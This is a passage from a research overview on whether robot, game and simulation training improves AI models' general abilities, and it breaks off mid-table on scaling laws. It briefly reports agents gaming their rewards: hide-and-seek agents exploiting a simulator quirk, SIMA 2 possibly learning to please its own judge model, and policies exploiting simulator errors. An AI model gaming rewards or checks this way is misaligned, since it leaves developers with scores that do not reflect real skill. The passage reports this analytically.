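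The second term is meant to prevent forgetting. The movement network starts with random parameters, so its early errors are large and could disrupt the rest of the system. The team therefore first trains it to turn written instructions into movements, without images, and then connects it to vision. The team highlights only manipulation and navigation results, such as 97.9% success on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks.

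The developers of all three systems took care to keep robot training from damaging general skills. This suggests that, in models of this size, any general benefit from robot data is smaller than the damage that unprotected training would do. Robot data could still teach something general while rehearsal prevents the damage.

### The largest credible spillover

The largest gain with a proper control is in spatial reasoning, where Wu and colleagues found an improvement of 4.4 points at the end of training and 1.9 on average. The gain came from images, not embodied data, and spatial reasoning is close to a physical skill even when the questions are in words. For the mostly non-physical tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and language, the best figure is a gain of 0.6 points from images in the same experiment. Late in training, the model with blanks improved by about that much with every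 additional 25 billion tokens, or 8% of its total training. The largest model with blanks scored nine points higher than the second-largest.

No experiment with robot recordings has shown a gain of even 0.6 points on such tests over a matched control. Reinforcement learning in games has improved models' mathematics in some experiments, but it is a different kind of training. The evidence suggests that training on recorded data has almost no effect on other abilities. However, the models were small, and most of the work on robot data aimed to make better robots, so few people were looking for other effects.

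### The experiment nobody has published

The largest model in the October experiment trained on 325 billion tokens, about an eightieth of the amount LeCun gives for a typical large language model. It scored about 50% on school mathematics problems that leading models now solve easily. The experiment couldn't have shown an effect on research mathematics or long programming tasks, because the model could do neither.

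A clean test of spillover at frontier scale would continue training three copies of one leading model, with equal computing power:

- One copy gets robot recordings and egocentric video, including the record of actions.
- A second gets the same video with blanks in place of the actions, which is the method Wu and colleagues used for images.
- A third gets more text.

All three would need the same rehearsal data and then the same reinforcement learning, since much of a modern model's skill at mathematics and coding comes from that stage. The final tests would use only text.

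Nobody has published such an experiment, including OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra can control robots. It would be expensive, and the companies that could afford it seldom disclose what they train on. A frontier experiment would also need tens of thousands of test questions, or many repeated runs, to detect an effect as small as the gain from images on non-physical tasks. On 1,000 questions that two equally good models each get right half the time, chance alone typically separates their scores by about two points, which is more than three times that gain.

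## Experiments that train agents in games and simulated worlds

An agent can learn by playing games in a simulated world instead of learning from recordings. In open-ended training, researchers build a world that keeps producing new problems and let an agent learn in it for a very long time. They hope the agent will develop general abilities, as animals did through evolution. This would raise general capability only if some of what the agent learns is useful outside that world.

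### Hide-and-seek

Researchers can make agents compete so that they push each other to improve, just as foxes and rabbits push each other to get faster. This produces an automatic curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that gets harder as the agents improve, without anyone having to design it.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with hide-and-seek, as they describe in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Two teams played in a simulated space with boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. Hiders earned a point for every moment that all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the opposite. Nobody earned anything for touching a box, yet six strategies appeared in turn:

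1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. Some 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in all, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
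6. Hiders responded by locking every box before building.

Baker and colleagues did not expect a seventh strategy, because there was little else to discover in the simulated world. The fifth strategy relied on a quirk of the simulator, which let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

They then gave the agents five new tasks in the same world, with the same kinds of objects. On three of them, agents with hide-and-seek experience learned slightly faster and ended up performing slightly better than agents without it. On a fourth, building a shelter around a cylinder, the experienced agents learned slightly more slowly than those starting from scratch, although hiders had built shelters in millions of games. A skill that barely carries over to a similar task in the same world is unlikely to help with something as different as algebra.

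### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Open-Ended Learning Team, Stooke and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a far more varied world from DeepMind in which a program generates landscapes, objects, opponents and goals. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. After training on 700,000 games, an agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve. It could even play capture the flag, which it had not trained on. It mostly relied on habits that work fairly well in many games, such as experimenting until it reached its goal, rather than on the best strategy for each game.

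Two years later, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added hidden rules to XLand in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. In one task, some pairs of objects turn into something useful when they touch and others vanish, and the agent has to find out which are which. This version allows more than 10^40 tasks. The team drew a pool of 25 billion tasks and trained an agent called AdA for 100 billion steps. At AdA's 7.5 steps a second, that is about 420 years of play.

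At any given moment, most tasks in such a pool have nothing to teach. Suppose a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. Many reinforcement learning methods adjust the agent according to how far each reward is from its average, so the variance of the reward gives a rough idea of how much the agent can learn:

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

The agent's success rate multiplied by its failure rate is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails. It is about 0.01 when the agent succeeds 1% of the time and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50%. An automatic curriculum therefore selects tasks of medium difficulty.

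AdA's most effective curriculum selected tasks by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task and the agent's own. Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so the program estimated regret from signs such as errors in the agent's predictions. It kept an archive of high-regret tasks for training and regularly tried out new ones. A new task replaced the lowest-regret task in the archive if its own regret was higher. As AdA improved, the tasks became more complex. Agents that trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse.

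AdA could also learn during a test. Its parameters stayed fixed, but its memory carried over from one attempt to the next (in-context learning). On 1,000 unseen tasks, extra attempts improved its score more than 80% of the time. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players, though the players complained of a lag that may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely comes up in XLand.

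These agents had become general within XLand. All the tests used the same controls and kinds of objects as the training. AdA received its goals in an artificial code and could respond only by moving and handling objects, so it could not attempt a question about algebra.

### Starting from a language model

Google DeepMind built SIMA 2 from a pretrained language model, Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's faster and less capable models. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how the team trained it to play 3D games by looking at the screen and issuing keyboard and mouse commands. SIMA 2 first imitated recordings of people playing, then practised by reinforcement learning. Across its ten training environments, which included the games No Man's Sky and Valheim, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players.

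The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 on two games that were not in its gameplay training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. Its success rate in both was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. People new to these games succeeded about 19% of the time on a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on a sample from ASKA. The team warns against reading much into the comparison between people and the agent, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

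SIMA 2's wide range of abilities seems to come mostly from Gemini. SIMA 1 learned from gameplay without a language model, and it could do little in new games. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French and Mandarin, although its gameplay training was all in English. When told to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it went to the red one. But the comparison with SIMA 1 is not controlled, because the team also changed the training data and added reinforcement learning.

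Gemini's knowledge was not enough by itself either. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the stronger Gemini Pro succeeded on 7.0%. The SIMA Team concluded that a model has to be trained specifically to act. Newer results make that conclusion less certain. In September 2026, *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on Craftax, a survival game, with no extra training. Astra earned 51.4% of the maximum reward in a single game, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.8%. Both models had an easier task than SIMA 2, because they saw the game as a grid of text symbols, played one move at a time and had help with memory and planning. In another comparison, Sol scored 11.4% with the text grid and 3.7% with images.

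Gameplay training made SIMA 2 worse at non-physical tasks. The SIMA Team had mixed Gemini's ordinary training data with the gameplay to prevent forgetting, but scores still fell relative to the original model:

| Test | After imitation | After imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

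The team calls these losses minor, which is fair if the aim is a good game-playing agent. But losing a fifth of the science score is a bad result for anyone hoping that training in a virtual world makes a model more intelligent in general. The team had no control model given the same amount of training on other data, so the games may not have caused all of the loss.

SIMA 2 can also improve without new human recordings. One copy of Gemini looks at the game and sets a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another copy of Gemini watches the video and gives a score out of 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, it at first reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. The same kind of judge gave both the training scores and the final scores,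 so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what the judge scores highly. Its progress through the game is stronger evidence that it improved. After training only on its own attempts in ASKA, it could build a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 could not.

### Training inside a predicted world

People have to program ordinary games, which limits how many worlds an agent can visit. A learned simulator avoids this programming by predicting what the player would see next. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a new world from a text description or an image, and a person or an agent can move around in it in real time. The SIMA Team ran SIMA 2's self-improvement loop in Genie 3's city scenes and found that the agent also got better at navigating most of the natural landscapes it had not trained in.

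Dreamer 4, which *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents, learns to act almost entirely inside such predictions. Its training has three stages:

1. A world model learns from recorded video and actions. It compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, then learns to predict the next list from the previous ones and the player's action.
2. The agent learns to imitate the recorded players, and a reward model learns to recognise success.
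3. The agent practises in imagination. It chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, the agent chooses again, and the reward model scores the imagined game.

Dreamer 4's world model learned from 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, according to a later version of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model's predictions were accurate enough for the agent to train without further play in the real game, though they take longer to generate than those of earlier Dreamer models.

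Errors in a predicted world can build up, because each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. If each predicted frame has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake, such as a wall that disappears when the agent turns round, 63% of imagined games will contain at least one mistake after 100 frames, and later frames may be wrong too. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by rewarding whatever works in the simulation. If walking through the missing wall leads to treasure, the agent will learn to do it, just as the hide-and-seek agents learned to ride boxes. One remedy is to corrupt some past frames while training the world model, so that it learns to make good predictions from imperfect frames. Dreamer 4's training objective is designed to stop errors from accumulating.

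Better predictions would let an agent practise more cheaply, but practice in a simulator built from recordings adds no facts about the world beyond those in the recordings. If the recordings never show what happens when someone mixes two chemicals, the simulator's prediction will be a guess, and an agent that trains in the simulator will learn that guess.

### From games to mathematics

The most promising evidence for spillover comes from much simpler games. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision and language model, on two of them. In Snake, the model saw a position from a recorded game and had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Neither game contained equations or worked solutions, but scores rose on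 several kinds of picture-based test:

| Test | Before | After both games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.7 | 50.6 | +2.9 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 | +12.3 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 | +26.8 |
| College subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 | +2.0 |

The gains were largest where the questions are most like the games. On general vision tests, the model's average hardly changed.

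Training on Snake alone raised the average on the first three kinds of test from 49.1 to 62.3, and Xie and colleagues ran controls to find out why. When they rewarded random moves instead of good ones, the average was 49.4, so the gain depended on learning to play well. When the model learned to imitate the right answers, without trial and error, the average fell to 47.2. With written descriptions of the board instead of pictures, the average was still 59.6, so most of the gain didn't depend on seeing anything. The prompts also included mathematical hints, such as advice to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. Without these, the average was 59.5.

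Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had language models play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves, entirely in text. They averaged each model's scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, and compared self-play with imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model:

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
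|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues found that, late in training, their model went through cases one by one in about 70% of both the games and the mathematics solutions they analysed. In poker, for example, this can mean working out that a player holding the lowest card loses one chip by folding and two by calling. The model's performance collapsed when it played a random opponent, and playing a fixed opponent helped only until the model had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

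The models that gained about ten points were base models, which have only been trained to predict text. These models can often do more than their first answers show, and training that rewards careful reasoning brings this out. The other two models in the table had already received further training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Ordinary instruction tuning also improves play in games. In six text games against another language model, an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% of the time, while the model trained on three of those games won 59.5%.

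In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base and got weaker results. The model's score on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, fell from 50% to 45% after training, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The drop amounts to only two problems, and the rerun still produced a gain of 18 points on another mathematics test. Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding wins also reinforces tricks that are useless elsewhere, such as remembering that a king beats a queen. They had GPT-4 rate how abstract the model's reasoning was and gave more weight to games with higher ratings, which raised the AMC-23 score to 60%. But those ratings add a stronger model's judgment of what good reasoning is, so the improvement can't be attributed to the games alone.

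### Whether other training would do the same

If games help only because they reward careful reasoning, training on mathematics should work about as well. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested this with three copies of Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems, using the same reinforcement learning settings, then gave all three copies and the original model 3,100 reasoning problems:

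| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Mathematics training therefore accounts for 6.3 of the 7.4 points that the games added. The remaining advantage of 1.2 points is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.0), but it may not come from acting in a world. A game can start from a new position each time, whereas the mathematics copy practised on the same 100 problems, and the test also included games and visual puzzles. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no clear change on competition mathematics or real software repairs.

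Training on puzzles with no world to explore can have similar effects. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model additionally trained only on logic puzzles. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a similar transfer from training on logical proofs. Imitating correct proofs did not produce this transfer, and neither did reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to the proof's correctness.

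So reinforcement learning helps only when the reward depends on getting the answer right and the task requires several steps of reasoning. Simple games meet both conditions, but so do mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Researchers still debate how far the benefits spread from one subject to another, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

The game experiments are better evidence for spillover than anything from robot recordings, but they are weak evidence for embodiment. A model that plays noughts and crosses in text barely has a body, and the Snake model wasn't playing continuously. SIMA 2 had much richer surroundings and had to control its movements, but it got worse at coding, mathematics and science.

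### What a richer world would need

XLand's 10^40 tasks are less varied than human writing. The original tasks are combinations of four shapes, three colours and a few relations such as "near" and "holding". A set of tasks can be this large without being varied. For example, there are also 10^40 ways to choose two 20-digit numbers to add, and anyone who has learned addition can do nearly all of them. Human text contains far fewer documents than XLand has tasks, but it covers subjects as different as contract law, organic chemistry and how to comfort a friend.

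When the Adaptive Agents Team increased the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion, its agents performed better on unseen tasks, especially when the model was larger. But the team also found that making the agent bigger helped less when the simulated world was too simple.

For simulated experience to cause a jump in general capability, the simulated world would have to contain problems whose solutions are useful outside it. Stalking a deer in Valheim takes patience and quick reactions, but nothing that would help with a proof. The problems would also have to keep getting harder as the agent mastered them, without simulator flaws that it could exploit instead. The world would have to teach more for the same computing power than the mathematics and programming problems developers already use, and keep that advantage as models improved. There is no sign of such a lasting advantage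 in the SIMA 2 and SPIRAL experiments. Self-play added 10.5 points to the 4-billion-parameter base model, 10.1 to the 8-billion-parameter one, and much less to models that could already reason well.

A simulated laboratory might supply problems that matter, because an agent could practise designing experiments in it. But its chemistry would be only as accurate as the equations or data behind it. If the agent found a surprising reaction, somebody would have to mix the real chemicals to learn whether it was a discovery or a bug in the simulation.

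## Experiments that move skills from simulation to real robots

Engineers test skills learned in simulation by running the trained network on a real robot and counting the successes. Simulated robots can practise much faster than real time, so if their skills carried over reliably, the shortage of physical data would largely disappear. Walking skills now mostly carry over reliably, and skills for picking up rigid objects are starting to. Handling soft materials and precise assembly remain difficult.

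### From simulator to robot

Most projects go through four steps:

1. Engineers build a scene in a physics simulator, including the robot's joints and motors and the objects it will handle.
2. A policy, which is the network that turns sensor readings into movements, learns the task in that scene. It learns by reinforcement, or by imitating a script that can solve the task because it knows the exact position of every object.
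3. Between attempts, the program randomly changes masses, friction, lighting, camera positions and the delay between a command and the movement. Roboticists call this domain randomisation.
4. Engineers run the policy on the real robot, either zero-shot or after some further training on real data.

The third step is there because of the sim-to-real gap. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the gap as a mismatch between two functions:

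simulated next state = f<sub>sim</sub>(*x*, *u*, *e*)

real next state = f<sub>real</sub>(*x*, *u*)

Here *x* is the current state, *u* is the robot's command and *e* stands for the simulator's settings, such as friction. A policy trained with a single value of *e* may work only at that value. Domain randomisation instead trains a policy to maximise its average reward over a range of values. If a policy can push a cup across both slippery and rough tables, the engineers don't need to know the friction of the real table, only that it probably falls within the range. But they can vary only what the simulator includes. If the simulated fingertips are rigid, varying their friction won't teach a policy how soft fingertips behave.

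Randomisation takes a lot of practice, which simulators can supply. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 4,000 simulated four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor (GPU), and updated their shared policy 1,500 times. Suppose each robot walked for half a second between updates, which was about the shortest stretch that worked:

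4,000 robots × 0.5 seconds × 1,500 updates = 3 million seconds ≈ 35 days

Training took about 20 minutes, and the robots gained experience roughly 2,500 times faster than real time. A day of training at that rate would give them nearly seven years of walking experience.

### OpenAI's robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. The policy earned reward for turning the block closer to the target, with a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. The simulator multiplied masses by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and friction by factors from 0.7 to 1.3, delayed commands, and gave the block small random shoves.

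The team's 6,144 processor cores produced about two years of simulated experience an hour. The policy learned the task in about three simulated years without randomisation, but needed about 100 simulated years, or 50 hours of real time, to reach the same performance with it. To test the policies, the researchers counted how many rotations the hand completed in a row, up to a maximum of 50. The policy trained with full randomisation had a median of 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand, while a policy trained without randomisation had a median of zero on the real hand.

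The policy also needed a memory. Without one, the median on the real hand was 3.5. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory correctly indicated 80% of the time whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The policy had apparently learned to detect properties of the block and adjust its movements to them.

A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, gave the same kind of hand a harder task. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to turn them without dropping the cube. The team set the ranges automatically rather than manually. Training began with one simulation matched to the real hand. A program then tested the policy at the edge of each range, widening the range if the policy did well and narrowing it if not. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied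 from about 60% to 140% of its real strength. The policy trained for several months, accumulating roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

| Policy | Half of a full scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks of training | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, using only cameras | 20% | 0% |

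Each row comes from ten trials on the real hand, so the best policy completed the full scramble twice. In the first three rows, sensors inside the cube reported how far each face had turned. The months of extra training and the automatic ranges both helped. On the older block task, the policy trained for two weeks with automatic ranges had a median of 11.5 rotations, compared with a median of 1 for the policy trained equally long with hand-chosen ranges.

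Akkaya and colleagues also reran the 2018 policy and found that its median had fallen from 13 rotations to 2. They suspected that changes to the hand and the simulation had caused the drop. If so, the earlier success had depended on careful tuning to one piece of hardware.

### Why walking transferred first

Rudin and colleagues used a fairly simple form of domain randomisation, varying the friction of the ground, adding noise to the sensor readings and pushing the robots every ten seconds. Robots that crossed their patch of ground moved on to a harder one, with step heights increasing from 5 to 20 centimetres. The resulting policies worked on a real ANYmal robot. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the startup Figure trained a humanoid robot to walk in simulation in 2025. Figure said the policy worked on the real robot "with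 no tweaks or changes".

A real robot cannot measure some of the information available in simulation, such as the exact friction under each foot. A Stanford robot learning course (2026) teaches a common solution. A teacher policy first learns to walk using all of that information, and a student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own joint and balance sensors.

Walking may also be easier to learn. Interconnects' *Pretraining quadrupeds* describes a 2022 experiment in which a four-legged robot learned to walk in the real world in 20 minutes, after its designers carefully restricted the movements it could try.

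Small errors matter less in walking than in handling objects. Rudin and colleagues' robots crossed rough ground that varied in height by 10 centimetres, and a robot that places one foot badly can often recover with the next. A gripper may fail if its position is off by a few millimetres. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, trained a policy to pick up objects in a randomised simulation, then tested it on a real table that was 6 millimetres higher than expected. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of trials and made a safety stop in 53.3%. A flexible gripper compensated for some of this mismatch, raising the success rate to 63.3% and cutting safety stops to 16.7% with no change to the policy.

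Contact is also hard to simulate. OpenAI's simulator treated the hand and the block as rigid, although real fingertips deform. When Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a ball instead of a block, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because they hadn't randomised how objects roll. Cloth and cables are even harder to simulate, because they can bend into countless shapes.

Some simulated scenes are also hard to build. A short program can generate any number of slopes and staircases, but a kitchen contains hundreds of objects with different shapes, weights and hinges. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, points out that simulation reduces physical testing, but that it takes a lot of work to build a simulation that captures whatever determines success.

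### MolmoBot

In March 2026, the Allen Institute for AI released MolmoBot, which learned to handle objects without any recordings from real robots. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes how the team placed simulated robots in many ready-made indoor scenes. Scripts with complete data on each scene chose a grasp, checked it for collisions and carried out the task. The team kept only the successful attempts, which gave them 1.7 million demonstrations, or about 5,700 hours. MolmoBot learned to imitate these from camera images, while the program varied lighting, surface textures, friction and camera positions.

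The team tested MolmoBot on a real robot arm in four rooms at two institutions. The task was to put objects such as a banana or a mug into the right container, and MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials. For comparison, π<sub>0.5</sub>, a leading robot model from Physical Intelligence trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2%.

The simulated data may not account for the whole difference. The team also trained a model with the design of π<sub>0</sub>, the predecessor of π<sub>0.5</sub>, on its simulated data alone. This model did much better than the original π<sub>0</sub>, so the simulated data clearly helped. But the model scored only 46.5%, close enough to π<sub>0.5</sub>'s 39.2% that chance could explain the gap. Most of MolmoBot's lead over π<sub>0.5</sub> therefore seems to come from its underlying model, Molmo2, and how the team trained it. Molmo2 had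 already learned from a large collection of images and text, so MolmoBot's visual ability did not come from simulation alone. The test also suited MolmoBot, since about two-thirds of its training hours involved putting objects in or next to other objects.

MolmoBot did less well on doors. A version trained only to open them grasped the handle in four of nine real trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults interfered with the test.

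Generating the data was much slower than simulating walking. A hundred GPUs produced about 88 hours of robot experience per hour. The program spent about half its time setting up scenes and choosing tasks, and it threw away failed attempts. The team still estimates that each GPU produced data 2.6 times as fast as a person teleoperating a real robot, at $2 to $5 per hour of data.

Another experiment by the team suggests that scenes might not have to be so varied. Performance at picking up objects improved as the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000. With the number of demonstrations fixed, adding more kinds of object helped in simulation but not on the real robot, and adding more houses made little difference in either. If the same is true of other tasks, the need for varied scenes is less of an obstacle than it seems. But MolmoBot handled only rigid objects and things with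 hinges or slides, and the team expects that reliable use may still require data from the place where the robot will work.

### Learning to write the robot's program

A policy can avoid part of the sim-to-real gap if it doesn't control the motors directly. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents tools and tests for coding models that control robots by writing programs. A program might call one tool to find a red cube in the camera image and another to work out how the arm can reach it.

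In the part of the project called CaP-RL, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, by reinforcement learning in simulation. The model wrote a program, the simulated robot ran it, and the reward depended on whether the task succeeded. Fu and colleagues gave the model exact object positions during training, so that a correct program would not fail because of a vision error. They then tested it with ordinary, imperfect vision, in 100 simulated trials per task and 25 on a real arm:

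| | Stacking cubes, simulated | Stacking cubes, real | Lifting a cube, simulated | Lifting a cube, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| After training | 44% | 76% | 80% | 84% |
| Program written by a human expert | 73% | 84% | 93% | 92% |

The skill transferred because the model learned to combine tools that work the same way in simulation and in reality. It didn't have to learn to map pixels directly to motor commands, a mapping that differences in lighting or friction could have broken. Stacking succeeded more often on the real arm than in simulation, but the human expert's program also did better on the real arm, so the real task was probably easier. Part of the improvement came from writing code that ran without errors, which is more a programming skill than a physical one.

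This approach depends heavily on the tools. Fu and colleagues tested 12 general models without training them on robots, and success rates fell as the researchers replaced convenient commands with more basic ones. With basic commands and only one attempt, no model matched the human experts' average of 88.5%. Agents did much better when they could try again, read a description of what had changed in the scene, and reuse functions from earlier programs. A system with all three matched or beat the experts' programs on four of seven tasks. But tools for locating and grasping a cube won't help much with a task that depends on touch, such as threading a needle.

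### Rebuilding real scenes

With a real-to-sim-to-real system, engineers can simulate the specific kitchen where a robot will work instead of trying to cover every possible kitchen. World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, acquired the startup SceniX in July 2026 to develop one. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) explains how the system records the robot, its surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, then rebuilds them as an interactive simulation. In a box-packing task, engineers ran the same sequence of movements in the simulation and on the real robot to check that the boxes moved the same way. The system then generates thousands of variations for training.

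World Labs says its robots learned complex tasks this way with "zero real-world training data". But the simulation was built from real recordings, so each new task still requires some work in the real world. World Labs also says that simulated tests predict which policies will do better on real robots. That could be as useful as the training, because developers could reject bad policies without testing them on a real robot.

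AI agents may make these simulations less work to build. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Eureka in which a language model writes the reward functions. These functions outperformed ones written by experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments. A successor, DrEureka, also chooses the ranges for domain randomisation, and its ranges worked as well as those designed by people on tasks that required dexterity.

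At the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, NVIDIA presented tools for simulating more delicate work. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA's account of the event, that the company's Isaac Lab 3.0 software can now model cables, cloth and other soft objects with a physics engine called Newton. On one test of vision-based handling, training ran up to 2.5 times as fast as with the previous version. MicroAGI, an NVIDIA partner, used the software to train a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables, in simulations that AI agents had created and calibrated.

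NVIDIA also introduced GR00T 2, a robot model that completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations of those tasks. This result is weak evidence about simulation, because GR00T 2 trained on a mixture of robot and human data, including 100,000 hours of egocentric video. Completing a task once also doesn't show that a robot can do it reliably all day. Newman (2026) similarly warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demonstration video might show the only success in a hundred attempts.

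### Vedder's last research agenda

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, published in November 2026, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argued that reinforcement learning in rebuilt simulations is the last major step robot learning needs. Vedder based this on the history of language models. Imitating text left them prone to stating wrong answers confidently, and reinforcement learning then made them more reliable.

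Vedder thinks robot models are still at the imitation stage and have similar problems with reliability. To address these, developers often have people correct the robot's mistakes and then train it on the corrections. Vedder considers this impractical for every new task. The alternative is to copy the task into a simulator and let the robot practise until it succeeds consistently. Vedder is highly confident that the winning approach will use traditional simulators, which calculate physics from programmed rules, rather than learned ones such as Genie 3.

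The comparison with language models is weakest for skills that depend most on the simulator, because a simulated cable only roughly behaves like a real one, whereas a proof checker applies the same rules in training as in use. O’Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, objects that a robot trained in a simulation built by AI agents will adapt to the simulator's assumptions instead of the friction and sensor noise of real machinery. More reinforcement learning could make this worse, since a policy can learn to exploit a simulator's errors, as the hide-and-seek agents did.

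The record of traditional simulators is also discouraging so far. Paxton (2026), in *Ep#101*, writes that reinforcement learning has greatly improved whole-body control of humanoid robots but not yet their handling of objects, which is very hard to simulate accurately. Paxton describes learned world models as one possible solution, though training a policy directly inside a powerful one takes too much computing power. A proposed compromise uses a large world model to predict what will happen and a small one to work out how to improve the policy.

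Better physics engines and cheaper scene-building might answer these objections. MolmoBot has already shown that traditional simulation can teach a robot to handle rigid objects, though it learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. CaP-RL used reinforcement learning, but its tools took care of most of the physical detail. Vedder's proposal still needs a convincing result on tasks where contact is difficult, with success rates from many trials on real robots.

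### Effects beyond robotics

These experiments strongly support the claim that embodied data makes better robots, even when the body is simulated. They don't show whether it improves other abilities, because the researchers tested robot tasks and not mathematics, science or ordinary programming. OpenAI's hand policy couldn't have been tested on those subjects, since it had no way to read a question.

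CaP-RL would be the easiest of these projects to extend because it trains an ordinary coding model. Researchers could give the model standard programming and mathematics tests before and after its robot training, and compare it with a control model trained on programming problems that don't involve robots.

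## How robot skill grows with hours of data

Developers can record real movements instead of simulating a robot's experience, and several have measured how skill grows with the hours of recordings. Most of the published curves, which cover only robot tasks, rise smoothly, and each further gain takes several times as much data as the last. If embodied data could cause a jump in capability, the curves should turn sharply upwards once there is enough data.

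Collections of robot training data have grown quickly. Google's early robot model RT-1 was trained on 130,000 episodes, each a single attempt at a task, while the later model π<sub>0</sub> was trained on about 10,000 hours of data, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The largest collections now hold hundreds of thousands of hours, most of them showing people's hands.

### How to read a scaling law

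A typical formula appears in Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which the robotics start-up published in November 2025:

error = (*D*<sub>c</sub> / *D*)<sup>α</sup>

Here *D* is the amount of training data, *D*<sub>c</sub> is a constant, and the exponent α governs how quickly the error falls. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2<sup>−α</sup>, however much data there was to begin with. Small differences in the exponent make an enormous difference to the cost of progress:

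| Exponent α | Error remaining after four times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
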